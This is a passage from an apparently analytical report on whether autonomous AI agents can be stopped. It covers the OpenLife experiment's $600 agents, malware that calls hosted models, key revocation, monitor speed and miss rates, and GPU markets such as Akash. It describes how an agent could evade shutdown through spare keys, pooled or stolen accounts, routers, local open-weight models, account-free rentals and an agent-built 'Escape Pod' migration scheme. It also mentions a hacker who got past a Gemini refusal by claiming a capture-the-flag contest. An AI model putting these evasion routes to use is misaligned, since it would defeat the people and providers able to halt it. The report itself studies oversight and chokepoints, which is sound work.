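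*Network Post-Mortem* (thoth, 2026) is an agent's own account of how a smaller network, daimon, failed in the same month. The network had 38 registered agents. Each woke every half hour on computing power that its operator paid for, so it could run only as long as someone kept paying. On 28 February somebody drained 1.365 ETH, Ethereum's currency, from the network, and thoth reports that most operators then stopped running their agents. The theft cannot explain every case, because the network's original agent had gone quiet a week earlier after three cycles.

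### OpenLife: six agents with $600 each

OpenLife is much better documented. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) wanted to see whether agents could maintain themselves in the real world, as living things do. The researchers, from the University of Tokyo, the company Alternative Machine and elsewhere, started with one agent, sami, in late March 2026 and added five more. They gave the agents no task. Each model call reduced the agent's budget, and an agent with nothing left would count as dead.

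Two of the six agents, sami and uro, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two others used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and the sixth used Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model running locally. Each agent started with $600.

At first a timer woke the agent every five minutes, and waking and going back to sleep used most of the daily budget. On its fourth day, sami reported that starting up 14 times had cost $10.22, half the day's budget, before it did any work. It had earned nothing, although it had submitted four pieces of code for cash rewards, each against more than 30 competing entries.

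The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program whose standing instructions described the agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the researchers removed that text and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, although other changes around the same time may have contributed.

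None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before the $600 ran out, even with more activity. From 9 May the researchers paid each agent a "basic income" of $15 a day, without which the experiment would have ended.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the agents were not yet good at sustained work of their own choosing. The models could solve problems they were given but were much weaker at finding problems worth solving. Second, there were very few ways for the agents to earn money.

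### Phone checks, CAPTCHAs and bans

Sign-up on most websites is designed for people. The OpenLife agents encountered phone verification, sign-up rules and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out software), so the researchers created the accounts themselves. They also repaired failures and made technical changes that the agents requested.

A sign-up check of this kind is a weak chokepoint against an agent with a human helper. The helper has to pass it only once, and afterwards the platform must notice that software is using the account. Several platforms apparently did. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife, sami's blog, lists what happened to each source of income:

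- **dev.to**, a site for programmers, banned the account after about 30 days of regular articles.
- **Zenn**, a Japanese equivalent, suspended it.
- **Qiita**, another Japanese site, limited how often it could post.
- **NEAR Agent Market**, where agents bid for jobs, produced only rejections.
- **ClawGig**, a similar market, produced no jobs.

dev.to and Zenn gave no reasons, so they may have objected to the volume of posts rather than to an AI author. All five sources failed within about 40 days. Yet sami kept running, because the money for its model calls came from the researchers and not from any of these sites. Cutting off an agent's income stops it only if it actually lives on that income.

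The experiment was also easy to stop, because the researchers monitored the agents, controlled their money and could halt any of them. The agents built an "Escape Pod" system that would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host had died. Masumori and colleagues report no actual migration and saw no attempts to bypass containment. An agent with a similar system outside a laboratory would be harder to stop, because switching off its host would trigger the move.

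### A $5 sale and the claim of self-employment

On day 85, in mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any assigned task. sami's blog also records a $50 payment in the second week for building a bot. The paper does not mention that job, possibly because the researchers were involved in it.

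Later press accounts turned this into a success story. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a research team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone, five ran out of money and shut down, and sami survived by working like a freelancer. The article is based on one thread on X and advises readers to treat the details with care.

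The paper contradicts most of the story. The researchers did not walk away, and all six agents, including sami, needed the allowance. The other five were still active in mid-June. sami's own posts also contradict the story. "I do not pay for my own existence," samiopenlife wrote in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* on 6 June.

The agent sami was still running in August, when its sales had improved a little. *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* (samiopenlife) reports 11 sales since June, for $55 in total. Masumori had set up the shop and the payments because sami could not do either. The post describes eleven people deciding to buy, but there were fewer buyers, since one reader had bought each of the first three volumes (samiopenlife, 2026, *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*).

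sami's figures for its costs are less reliable. One post gives $870 after 58 days, which is exactly $15 a day, and another gives $2,370 after 79 days, which is exactly $30 a day. The paper's figures of $600 followed by $15 a day imply at most about $1,100 by then. sami probably multiplied an assumed daily budget by the number of days instead of adding up bills.

sami's revenue was nowhere near its costs, so it did not meet the funding condition, E[R] ≥ C_op. Between the first book sale on 14 June and the eleventh on 12 August, sami took in $55 over 60 days, or about $0.92 a day before the shop's fees. If its allowance was still $15 a day and it used all of it, revenue covered about 6% of the cost. It would have had to sell three books a day, and it sold about one every five and a half days.

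This estimate is generous because it leaves out the researchers' labour, which would have cost far more than the model calls. But the $15 was an allowance, not the minimum sami needed to keep running. An agent can spend less by waking less often or using a cheaper model.

### Whether poverty is enough

Cheaper models weaken the case for relying on agents to run out of money. Christopher points out that an agent that runs constantly can still build up a large bill, even though prices have been falling. But according to Fortune Cat's post, moving to a smaller model saves about 90%. The table shows how a 90% saving would affect sami's finances and how long a $600 gift would then last. The changes in sales are assumptions.

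| Case | Income a day | Cost a day | Share of cost covered | How long $600 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales from June to August 2026 | $0.92 | $15.00 | 6% | 43 days |
| 90% saving, same sales | $0.92 | $1.50 | 61% | 2.8 years |
| 90% saving, half the sales | $0.46 | $1.50 | 31% | 1.6 years |
| 90% saving, twice the sales | $1.83 | $1.50 | 122% | Indefinitely |

Even when the agent still loses money, the loss becomes small enough for modest savings to cover for years. Some agents may hardly need a large language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that rent servers with bitcoin and copy themselves onto them, guided only by economic settings that each copy inherits. The researchers have tested the programs on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, ahead of a full live launch.

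Cheaper models also reduce what an agent can charge. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) described more than a dozen emails that the news site Futurism had received in six weeks from agents on a network called iLands. Many offered to write articles for money, but Tangermann pointed out that Futurism could generate such articles with ChatGPT for free. One agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, and its service had attracted no orders in 26 days.

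Other recent earnings are also small. An agent selling tools to programmers made $54 from two sales in ten weeks, according to Olivia's *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54* (2026). iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* features an AI singer that licensed two songs for $100, a writer with its first paying reader, and an agent that won a commission by emailing a philosopher. The company chose these successes to advertise itself, and the largest would have covered sami's allowance for less than a week.

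The typical agent's income may matter less than the best one's. iLands counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026, including those in a low-power mode. If only one in a thousand could cover its costs, there would be about 78 self-supporting agents, and any that could copy themselves would multiply while the others disappeared. Wen expects most automatons to fail and a few to do very well. Nobody has published evidence of such a success, but an agent making good money would have little reason to publicise it. OpenLife also used models well behind today's best, so its results are weaker evidence of what agents could earn now.

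Gifts weaken the argument even more. Anyone can send money to a wallet whose address is public, and an automaton's creator can add $5 with one command. Most of the agents here already depended on such help, from Wen's credit cards, the OpenLife researchers or operators like thoth's, who kept paying after the rest of the network had failed. At $15 a day, sami cost about $450 a month, which one enthusiast could afford. If the 90% saving applied and sales stayed the same, the $20 that Yun wanted would keep an agent like sami running for over a month.

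An agent may also survive a period with no money. sami stopped whenever it used up its daily allowance and started again when the budget reset at 7 a.m., as samiopenlife explains in *What $15 a Day Buys You*. An agent that rents its own server is at greater risk, because the host may delete an unpaid machine along with the only copy of the wallet key. If someone has kept a copy of its files, the agent can restart when a new donor funds it.

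The reliability of the stop depends on who enforces it. An automaton can edit most of its own code, so the rule that it stops when its balance reaches zero is only as reliable as the supplier's refusal to serve it for free. In Suzuki's design, the blockchain enforces the stop, so the agent cannot remove the rule, but that agent cannot yet earn the money it needs to run.

People trying to stop an agent also can't usually choose when it runs out of money. A harmful agent with savings can keep running while its books sell badly, and an agent that steals or defrauds people may be better funded than an honest one. The OpenLife researchers could have stopped all six agents by ending the allowance, because they were the only substantial source of money. When the money comes from many unconnected donors, no single donor can stop the agent, so a company that handles the money or that the agent pays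 has to refuse to serve it.

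## Malware that calls a hosted language model: revoking keys and accounts

An agent that uses a hosted model API needs the model company's service at every step. The company can refuse the agent's requests without finding its server, wallet or makers. Automatons called hosted models through keys that Conway held, and tee_hee called them through OpenRouter, but there appears to be no public account of a provider cutting off either.

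The nearest real test of revoking keys and accounts comes from malware, found from 2025 onwards, that needs a hosted model to work. Most of these programs are simpler than agents. They send requests that a person wrote in advance and run whatever comes back, and people choose the victims. But like agents that use a hosted model, they need a key that somebody else can cancel.

### What a model company can refuse, and what it can see

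To use a hosted model, a customer registers an account, usually adds a way to pay, and receives an API key, a long string of characters that their software sends with every request. The hosting company's servers check the key before the model runs. The company can revoke a single key, which blocks requests from every program that uses it, or close the account and cancel all its keys. It can also refuse requests from a particular country or withdraw a model.

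Blocking a country is the least precise of these measures. The company has to judge location from network addresses and payment details, and a customer can send requests through a machine in another country. Hacking groups already run relay networks for this kind of purpose. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a group linked to China used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on software for managing such a network. An agent on rented servers may not need a relay, because it can rent servers in a permitted country.

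Withdrawing a model affects every customer, so companies normally announce it well ahead. Withdrawal can still disable a program that nobody maintains. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes MalTerminal, a program that asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a machine remotely. MalTerminal called an OpenAI web address that the company had marked for retirement in early November 2023, and the researchers used that date to estimate the program's age. Once a company shuts such an address, any program that relies on it fails until somebody edits the code. An agent that can edit its own code, as automatons can, would have time to make the change before the shutdown.

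The company hosting the model receives everything the software sends to the model. For an agent, that can include its instructions, its memory and the results of its last action. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

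But the company cannot see what happens to the model's output or check whether a customer's story is true. The same report describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini for help breaking into a system and was refused. The hacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking game, and got the help. Google points out that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless.

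A self-sovereign agent may be harder to recognise than a hacker. If it writes articles and pays its bills, its requests look like those of many paying customers and may not break any rules. Anyone who wants to stop the agent would first have to link it to an account. The company hosting the model could search its logs for the text of the agent's public posts around the time they appeared, if it keeps logs and is willing to look.

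### LameHug and its 284 keys

LameHug is a program that steals documents. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found it on 10 July 2025 in emails to government bodies, inside an archive disguised as a ministry document. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government. Google, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, had identified it in June and describes it as the first malware Google saw querying a language model in a live operation.

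The program works in four steps:

1. The victim opens what appears to be an image generator.
2. In the background, the program sends prewritten requests to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models and runs them for customers. One request asks for commands that collect information about the computer, and another asks for commands that copy the user's documents into one folder.
3. A model called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct returns the commands, and the program runs them without checking them.
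4. The program uploads the results to a server that the attackers control.

Each request to Hugging Face needs a key. SentinelLABS found 284 different keys in the samples it examined, while the security company Cato Networks counted about 270, according to The Hacker News (2025). The keys came from a collection of leaked credentials circulating since 2023, so they probably belonged to ordinary Hugging Face customers.

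Revoking the keys would disable the program because it contains only requests for commands and has nothing to run without a reply from the model. SentinelLABS calls this type of malware "brittle" for that reason. Revocation does not recover documents the attackers already have, though, or remove the program from the victim's computer.

SentinelLABS does not report whether Hugging Face cancelled the keys, or how quickly. Google saw the program in live use about two years after the keys leaked, so presumably some still worked. Their owners could have cancelled them but may not have known about the leak. Hugging Face could also have cancelled them if someone had given it the list or it had searched for leaked keys itself.

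The number of keys suggests that the attackers expected to lose some. As an illustration, suppose that a copy of the program can try all 284 and that 99% of them, at random, no longer work. The chance that at least one still works is

1 − 0.99^284 ≈ 94%

so removing leaked keys one at a time, as owners happen to notice, would hardly affect the program. Anyone who obtains a copy can read all the keys in it, however, and send them to Hugging Face together. The chance then falls to zero for that copy. Spare keys protect against separate losses and are useless against one provider with a complete list.

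Researchers can easily list the keys that malware uses, but they may be unable to do this for an agent. SentinelLABS could search for keys because malware has to run on its victims' machines, where researchers can collect it, whereas an agent's program stays on its own server. If the agent's key is inside a TEE, as tee_hee's API keys probably were, even the server's owner can't read it, and only the model company can tell which key the agent is using.

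Revoking every key that turns up in public would affect many innocent people. Among files uploaded over a year to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, SentinelLABS found more than 7,000 that contained over 6,000 different language model keys in total. Almost all were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake or carelessness. Cancelling those keys would break the programs, but it would also stop strangers from running up the developers' bills.

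### Malware that expects a refusal

PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google found in early June 2025, uses Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. Its author specified the "latest" version of a model rather than a fixed version, so the program could keep working after Google retired a model. But its code contained a single API key, which one version copied into each rewritten program. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved while the program was still in testing.

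PROMPTFLUX needed Gemini only to rewrite its own code. It also tries to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared folders, which doesn't require a model. Without its API key, it could have kept doing this, but its code would have stopped changing, making it easier for antivirus software to detect.

PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, is closer to an agent. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the screen. Gemini replies with a tap or a swipe, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Its operators can send it a new Gemini key over the same channel they use to control it, so revoking one key delays them only until they find another. An agent with no operator has nobody to send it a new key unless a supporter chooses to help.

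QUIETVAULT is malware that steals programmers' passwords and access tokens. It uses AI tools that the victim has already installed, and Google doesn't mention it carrying a key of its own. If those tools call a hosted model, the model's provider sees the requests coming from the victim's account, and suspending that account cuts off the victim as well as the malware.

The table compares these programs with PromptLock, which used a local model. The last column is inferred from how each program works.

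| Program | How it reaches a model | What still works after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Hugging Face keys, 284 across its samples | Almost nothing, since the model supplies the commands |
| MalTerminal | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Almost nothing, since the model writes the attack code |
| PROMPTFLUX | One Gemini key in its code | Copying itself to other drives, without new disguises |
| PROMPTSPY | A Gemini key that its operators can replace | The operators' own remote access to the phone |
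| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's machine | Theft of access tokens, with a less thorough search for others |
| PromptLock | An open-weight model run locally | Everything, since no model company is involved |

Agents resemble LameHug more than PROMPTFLUX, because a model makes nearly all their decisions. By cutting off that model, a model company can stop an agent from working out how to recover, which few other providers can do. If an issuer freezes an agent's money, for example, the agent can still use its model to decide what to do next. An agent that loses its model can recover only if its developer had already written a fallback into ordinary code, or if the agent had arranged a second model before losing the first.

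Cutting off access suddenly is therefore more effective than doing it gradually. Warnings, tighter usage limits and announced model retirements are fair to ordinary customers, but they give an agent time to find another supplier.

### How quickly a company can act

In November 2026, OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It covers research inside the company, not customers' agents. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes the mechanism. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh on every request.

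If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the model stops answering until Control Room is working again. OpenAI can accept that for its own research, but a company selling a model to millions of customers would find it much harder, because a fault in the shutdown system would cut them all off. OpenAI says its public services already have their own ways of taking a model offline.

Finding a reason to stop an agent takes much longer than stopping it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, under the rules OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into Hugging Face, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. That review can take about 50 times as long as the stop, and it starts only after an alert. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have raised an alert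 more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic has published results from a test of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, in which it ran each attack past the monitor ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the remaining 12 or so only some of the time. The tests simulated sabotage by Anthropic's own model, so the rates for customers' agents may be quite different. But they show that a company with a fast and dependable way to stop a model can still miss many of the attacks it should stop.

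Closer monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company is doing this for its internal research, and doing the same for every customer would either raise prices or reduce profits.

Revoking access quickly matters because attacks have become fast. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that a criminal group, TeamPCP, used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. A ban the next day would have come too late. It could still be adequate against an agent designed to run for months, if the agent can't open another account.

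Google reports disabling the assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY but does not say how many accounts it closed or how long after discovery it closed them. Without such figures, nobody can estimate the takedown rate for hosted models, which is needed to apply Qu and colleagues' condition for replication.

### Stolen keys, pooled accounts and routers

A banned customer can look for another way to reach the same models. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that attackers prefer stolen, free or unguarded access even before a ban, because model companies close accounts linked to attacks and payments leave a trail for investigators. Some intermediaries also accept bitcoin.

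Prices for compromised AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarises another of Google's reports. The report attributes the increase to growing demand, though bans that made working accounts scarcer could also explain it. Either way, an agent that bought such an account would pay more for access that could end whenever the real owner noticed the bill.

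In one case, a thief used a leaked access token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account, at the victim's expense. An agent supplied this way could run until somebody noticed, and then either the victim or the cloud company could switch it off.

Stolen keys will probably remain available. In March 2026 TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used programming tools, including LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their software to models from many companies. Google warned that the incident could expose many AI keys.

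Other groups get access by opening many accounts. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked group that tried to use a published program to register premium AI accounts automatically. The program was supposed to get through CAPTCHAs and text-message checks, then immediately cancel each subscription. A second group combined accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI into one pool, so that losing one account would make little difference.

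These cases weaken the evidence from RepliBench and OpenLife, where agents struggled to sign up for services. Ordinary software can apparently do part of the sign-up process, and an agent could run it. Passing a check that compares a passport with a live face would be harder to automate, but Google also found underground sellers offering faked images to get past identity checks at financial firms.

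SecurityWeek concludes that hackers whose accounts Google closes will move, adapt and carry on. That is probably true of organised groups, which have people to replace what they lose. It is less certain for an agent with no operator, which must maintain a spare account and switch to it without help. The malware cases may therefore understate how much a ban would harm such an agent.

Routers such as OpenRouter, which tee_hee used, make such preparations much simpler by giving a customer one account and one key for models from many companies. If one company withdraws its model, the customer can name another in the next request without opening a new account. The model company receives the requests from the router and may not know which customer sent them. Google says the private routers that hackers set up can similarly "mask individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring".

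But a commercial router is also a chokepoint. Its operator can see which account sent each request and close that account, which would cut the agent off from every model it reached through it. A model company could also ask the operator to block a customer. If the operator refused, the model company would have to either tolerate the agent or cut off the router and all its ordinary customers. Google recommends that model companies study the network traffic of such intermediaries, which might let them block more selectively.

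Services sold as alternatives to a major AI provider may still depend on that provider. SentinelLABS notes that criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT are often ChatGPT with extra instructions meant to defeat its safety rules. If OpenAI closes the seller's account, every buyer loses the service. An agent that used two such services would have no real backup, because both would depend on OpenAI.

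The kill switches that software companies sell to businesses are of little use against this malware, because somebody building an agent to be unstoppable would not install one. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, offers a kill switch that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, MuleSoft says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which may be true of agents whose credentials MuleSoft manages.

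### Switching to an open-weight model

Like LameHug, the ransomware PromptLock has a model write its code while it runs, but it uses an open-weight model running locally, so there is no key to revoke and no model company to read its requests. Samples appeared on VirusTotal on 25 August 2025, and the security company ESET announced it as the first ransomware to use AI. It turned out to be a university research project.

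SentinelLABS found that PromptLock's instructions to the model included a list of mistakes to avoid, such as using symbols that the programming language did not accept. Its developers probably added the list after the model kept making those mistakes.

LameHug's model, Qwen2.5-Coder, is also open-weight. The attackers ran it through Hugging Face, but with suitable hardware they could have run it themselves. If a host refuses to serve a program like this, the program loses access to that host's computers. Any other host can offer an identical copy of the model, so the program loses no ability by moving.

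The main obstacle to running a model locally is memory. The minimum is roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where the parameters are the numbers that make up the model. Developers usually publish them with 16 bits each, and users can round them to 4 bits at some cost in quality. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is handling.

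| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 32 billion (LameHug's model) | 64 GB | 16 GB | A home computer with a large graphics card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One data-centre GPU with 80 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight such GPUs |

These figures help explain why LameHug called a hosted service. Few office computers in a Ukrainian ministry would have had 16 GB of memory to spare, and somebody might have noticed a download of that size. An agent on its own server doesn't have to hide, so it is limited mainly by cost. At $1 an hour, for example, a suitable machine would cost $24 a day, more than the $15 each OpenLife agent received for all its expenses. An agent that calls its model only occasionally would probably spend less by paying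 per request at a service that hosts open-weight models. Some of these services accept cryptocurrency without requiring an account.

An agent that switches from a leading closed model also gives up some ability, and small differences add up over long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, that a mistake at any step ruins it, and that the closed model gets each step right 99% of the time while the open-weight model manages 97%. The chances of finishing are

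0.99^50 ≈ 61% and 0.97^50 ≈ 22%

so a difference of two percentage points per step removes almost two-thirds of the successes. These rates are invented, and an agent that checks its work and retries would suffer less. An agent that lives on paid work would still probably lose income, at a time when it might also have to pay for hardware.

The loss may not matter for an agent whose only goal is to keep running. A model that fits on a home computer can easily write one-line commands like those LameHug's model wrote. One of the OpenLife agents ran on an open-weight model, and so did the program that copied itself between weakly defended machines in the experiments by Air and colleagues.

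Attackers have so far accepted the risks of hosted models when they wanted the best ones. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* discusses the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group risked exposure by sending that work through an American company, presumably because a weaker model would have done it worse. As open-weight models improve, fewer tasks will justify that risk.

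Just Security also expects "agentic implants", small models that run on compromised computers and make decisions without outside guidance. It says Google has already reported early versions, but Google's 2025 report only partly supports this. LameHug called a model over the internet, QUIETVAULT used tools already on its victims' computers, and PromptLock ran its own model but was a research project.

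Once developers publish a model's parameters, they cannot take back the copies. The remaining way to cut off an agent that runs such a model is to deny it hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence, so that an authority could stop a model by withdrawing the licence. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need much better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to require it. Licensing advanced chips would also do little to stop the smaller models in the table, which can run on computers that people already own.

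## Renting computing power without an account: Akash, Phala and similar markets

An agent that runs an open-weight model does not depend on a model company, but it still needs a machine. It can rent one on a GPU marketplace without the identity checks that ordinary cloud companies generally require. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes computing power that anyone can buy "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting".

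On Akash, the best documented of these markets, a host does have to consent to each rental by making an offer, although the host's software usually makes the offer for them.

### One rental on Akash

Akash matches tenants with hosts through a blockchain. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* sets out the stages of a rental:

1. The tenant publishes an order that states the hardware needed and the highest acceptable price. The tenant also pays a deposit of at least $5 or so into escrow, an account that the blockchain's rules control.
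2. Hosts bid for the job, usually within two minutes. The order closes after about five.
3. The tenant accepts a bid, which creates a lease at a fixed price.
4. The tenant sends the details of the program directly to the host, which typically has it running within a minute.
5. The blockchain pays the host from the escrow account about every six seconds.

Nobody reviews the tenant at any stage. Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide* includes a log in which a host's software detects an order and completes a bid a third of a second later. The software checks whether the host has the hardware to spare. The order shows the tenant's blockchain address, so a host could refuse particular addresses if it had a list of them.

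A lease ends when the tenant or the host closes it, or when the deposit runs out. Akash says hosts rarely close leases. A host that evicts a tenant cannot keep the rest of the deposit, because only the tenant can close the order and recover the money. An evicted agent therefore loses its machine but can spend the remaining deposit on another one.

An agent can run on Akash only while its deposit lasts. At $2 an hour, $5 pays for two and a half hours, and Akash sends no warning when the balance is low. An agent that miscalculates will stop running even if no one intervenes.

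Akash's public ledger records the addresses of both tenant and host for each lease, so anyone who knows which address an agent rents from can look up its current host. At an ordinary cloud company, only the company could provide that information, and it might want a court order first. The ledger doesn't necessarily identify the host's owner. In the guide's sample record, the fields for the host's email address and website are blank, but the record includes the internet address of its server.

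A change in the method of payment has also removed a chokepoint. In 2025 tenants spent about $807,000 in USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze, according to Akash Network. Since 23 March 2026 they have paid in ACT, a dollar credit that holders cannot transfer to each other. Akash Network says the system creates ACT by destroying an equal value of AKT, the market's own token. Circle could still freeze an agent's USDC before the agent exchanged it for AKT, but it could not freeze the ACT afterwards.

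### Who controls the supply

Akash had 61 active hosts in May 2026, according to AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* (2026). *Akash Network AKT* (indiebuidl, 2026) lists the same number for 23 June, along with 249 GPUs, of which tenants were using 119. More than 11,000 ordinary processors were in use in May, and an agent that buys its model calls elsewhere needs only one.

The GPUs depend heavily on a subsidy. Since 2024, holders of AKT have voted to spend money from a shared treasury on GPU contracts with hosts. Overclock Labs, the company that leads Akash's development, arranges the contracts. The first two rounds had brought in more than 800 GPUs by September 2025, according to Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*. As those contracts neared their end, Akash Network's *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program* warned that the network would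 lose the machines without new money. It proposed that the treasury help pay for 120 GPUs for a year, and the token holders agreed.

| GPU | Number | Contract rate per hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 64 | $2.00 | $48.00 |
| H100 | 24 | $1.50 | $36.00 |
| A100 | 32 | $0.82 | $19.68 |

Tenants may pay more or less than these rates, because hosts set their own bids.

If all 120 GPUs were online in June, they made up 48% of the total. Another 32 from an earlier round would raise the share to 61%. Although the market has 61 hosts, it may get about half of its GPUs, or more, through contracts that one company negotiated. The hosts run the machines, but Overclock Labs collects the revenue from the 120 GPUs and could probably persuade their hosts to drop a tenant.

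Overclock Labs has only a small financial reason not to act against a harmful agent. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) would let the company keep 10% of the revenue from ordinary rentals and 30% from reserved capacity. If an agent rented one A100 at the contract rate, the company's 10% would come to about $2 a day. Bad publicity from the agent could easily cost more.

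Two current plans would have opposite effects on how widely Akash's computing power is spread. Akash has opened sign-ups for Homenode, which would add many small hosts by letting people rent out GPUs in their homes. The other plan, Starcluster, would put machines owned by the network into commercial data centres with vetted operators. Own Your Mind, an unsigned site that rates such projects, counts Starcluster as a step towards centralisation.

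The token holders have the most power over the market as a whole. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they voted overwhelmingly to abandon Akash's own blockchain and move to Solana. An agent written for the old blockchain would have to adapt, much as an agent must when a model company retires a model. But token holders would struggle to use a vote against a single tenant, because campaigning and voting take time and the tenant could switch to an address the rule didn't cover.

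Software that rents computing power through Akash's web console needs an API key, as an example from Akash Network shows, and whoever runs the console could revoke that key. An agent can avoid this control by sending its orders straight to the blockchain, though it still needs an RPC provider or its own blockchain node.

### Whether an evicted agent would find another GPU

GPUs may be harder to rent on Akash than the number of hosts implies. In *Akash Network*, a review for a ranking of cloud companies, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent GPUs when the market listed 64 active hosts. They could not get an H100 or an H200. They then asked for an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and gave up after a few hours without receiving a bid. They concluded that Akash was basically not ready for any workloads.

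Other tenants evidently had more luck. They opened 43,540 leases in the first quarter of 2026, and an average of 583 were active at any time, according to figures from the research firm Messari that TokenPost reports. Dividing the average number of active leases by the number opened per day gives the average length of a lease:

583 ÷ (43,540 ÷ 90) ≈ 1.2 days

This average probably combines many rentals of a few minutes with some that last for months. Either way, restarting on a new machine is routine on Akash. According to Akash's guide for hosts, they can also lose leases accidentally during maintenance if they forget to stop one program first. An agent designed for such a market would already have to cope with losing its host, so an eviction would be much like an ordinary interruption.

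The wider GPU market affects how long an evicted agent would wait for replacement capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. In a shortage like that, an agent with a small budget could lose its place to a company willing to pay more, even if no host objected to the agent.

### Sealed hosts and services that sell model calls

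On an ordinary Akash machine, the host controls the hardware and could read an agent's wallet key from memory. The agent therefore risks having its money stolen each time it moves to another unknown host. In mid-2026, Akash Network acknowledged that tenants had no trustworthy way to judge hosts and described new work on verifying them.

Phala, whose cloud hosted the Spore.fun agents, runs programs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), so the host can switch a machine off but cannot see what the program is doing. The host would have to rely on an outside complaint that identifies the right machine. An agent that relies on a TEE also has fewer hosts to choose from, since it needs one with the right kind of chip. Akash added support for TEEs in the second quarter of 2026, which should ease this constraint.

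Other markets could be much larger, but nobody knows how much of their capacity is real. *Akash Network pitches the Homenode thesis* lists Nosana and io.net as similar markets and says that io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026. If only 1% were available, io.net would still have about 12 times as many as Akash. The article's numbers need caution, though, because it also gives Akash roughly 18,000 active leases, about 30 times Messari's average. Allen and colleagues call for independent measurements of these networks, partly because a host can lie about what its machine can do.

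An agent can avoid renting a GPU by buying its model calls from Venice.ai, one of the services that sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. The agent then needs only a cheap server for the rest of its program. But Venice.ai is a single company and could refuse requests or payments it linked to a particular agent. OpenRouter also takes cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues note, but its customers need a key.

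Services like these may depend on the GPU markets. In a late 2024 proposal, Akash Network named Venice.ai among the tenants its subsidised GPUs had attracted. An agent using Venice.ai as a backup for Akash at that time could have lost both if the same hosts had failed or refused service. It is unclear whether Venice.ai still rents there.

### When a host did refuse

There is no well-documented case of a host on one of these markets evicting an AI agent. Akash does not say how many leases its hosts close, or why. The closest precedent involves a conventional hosting company and ordinary software.

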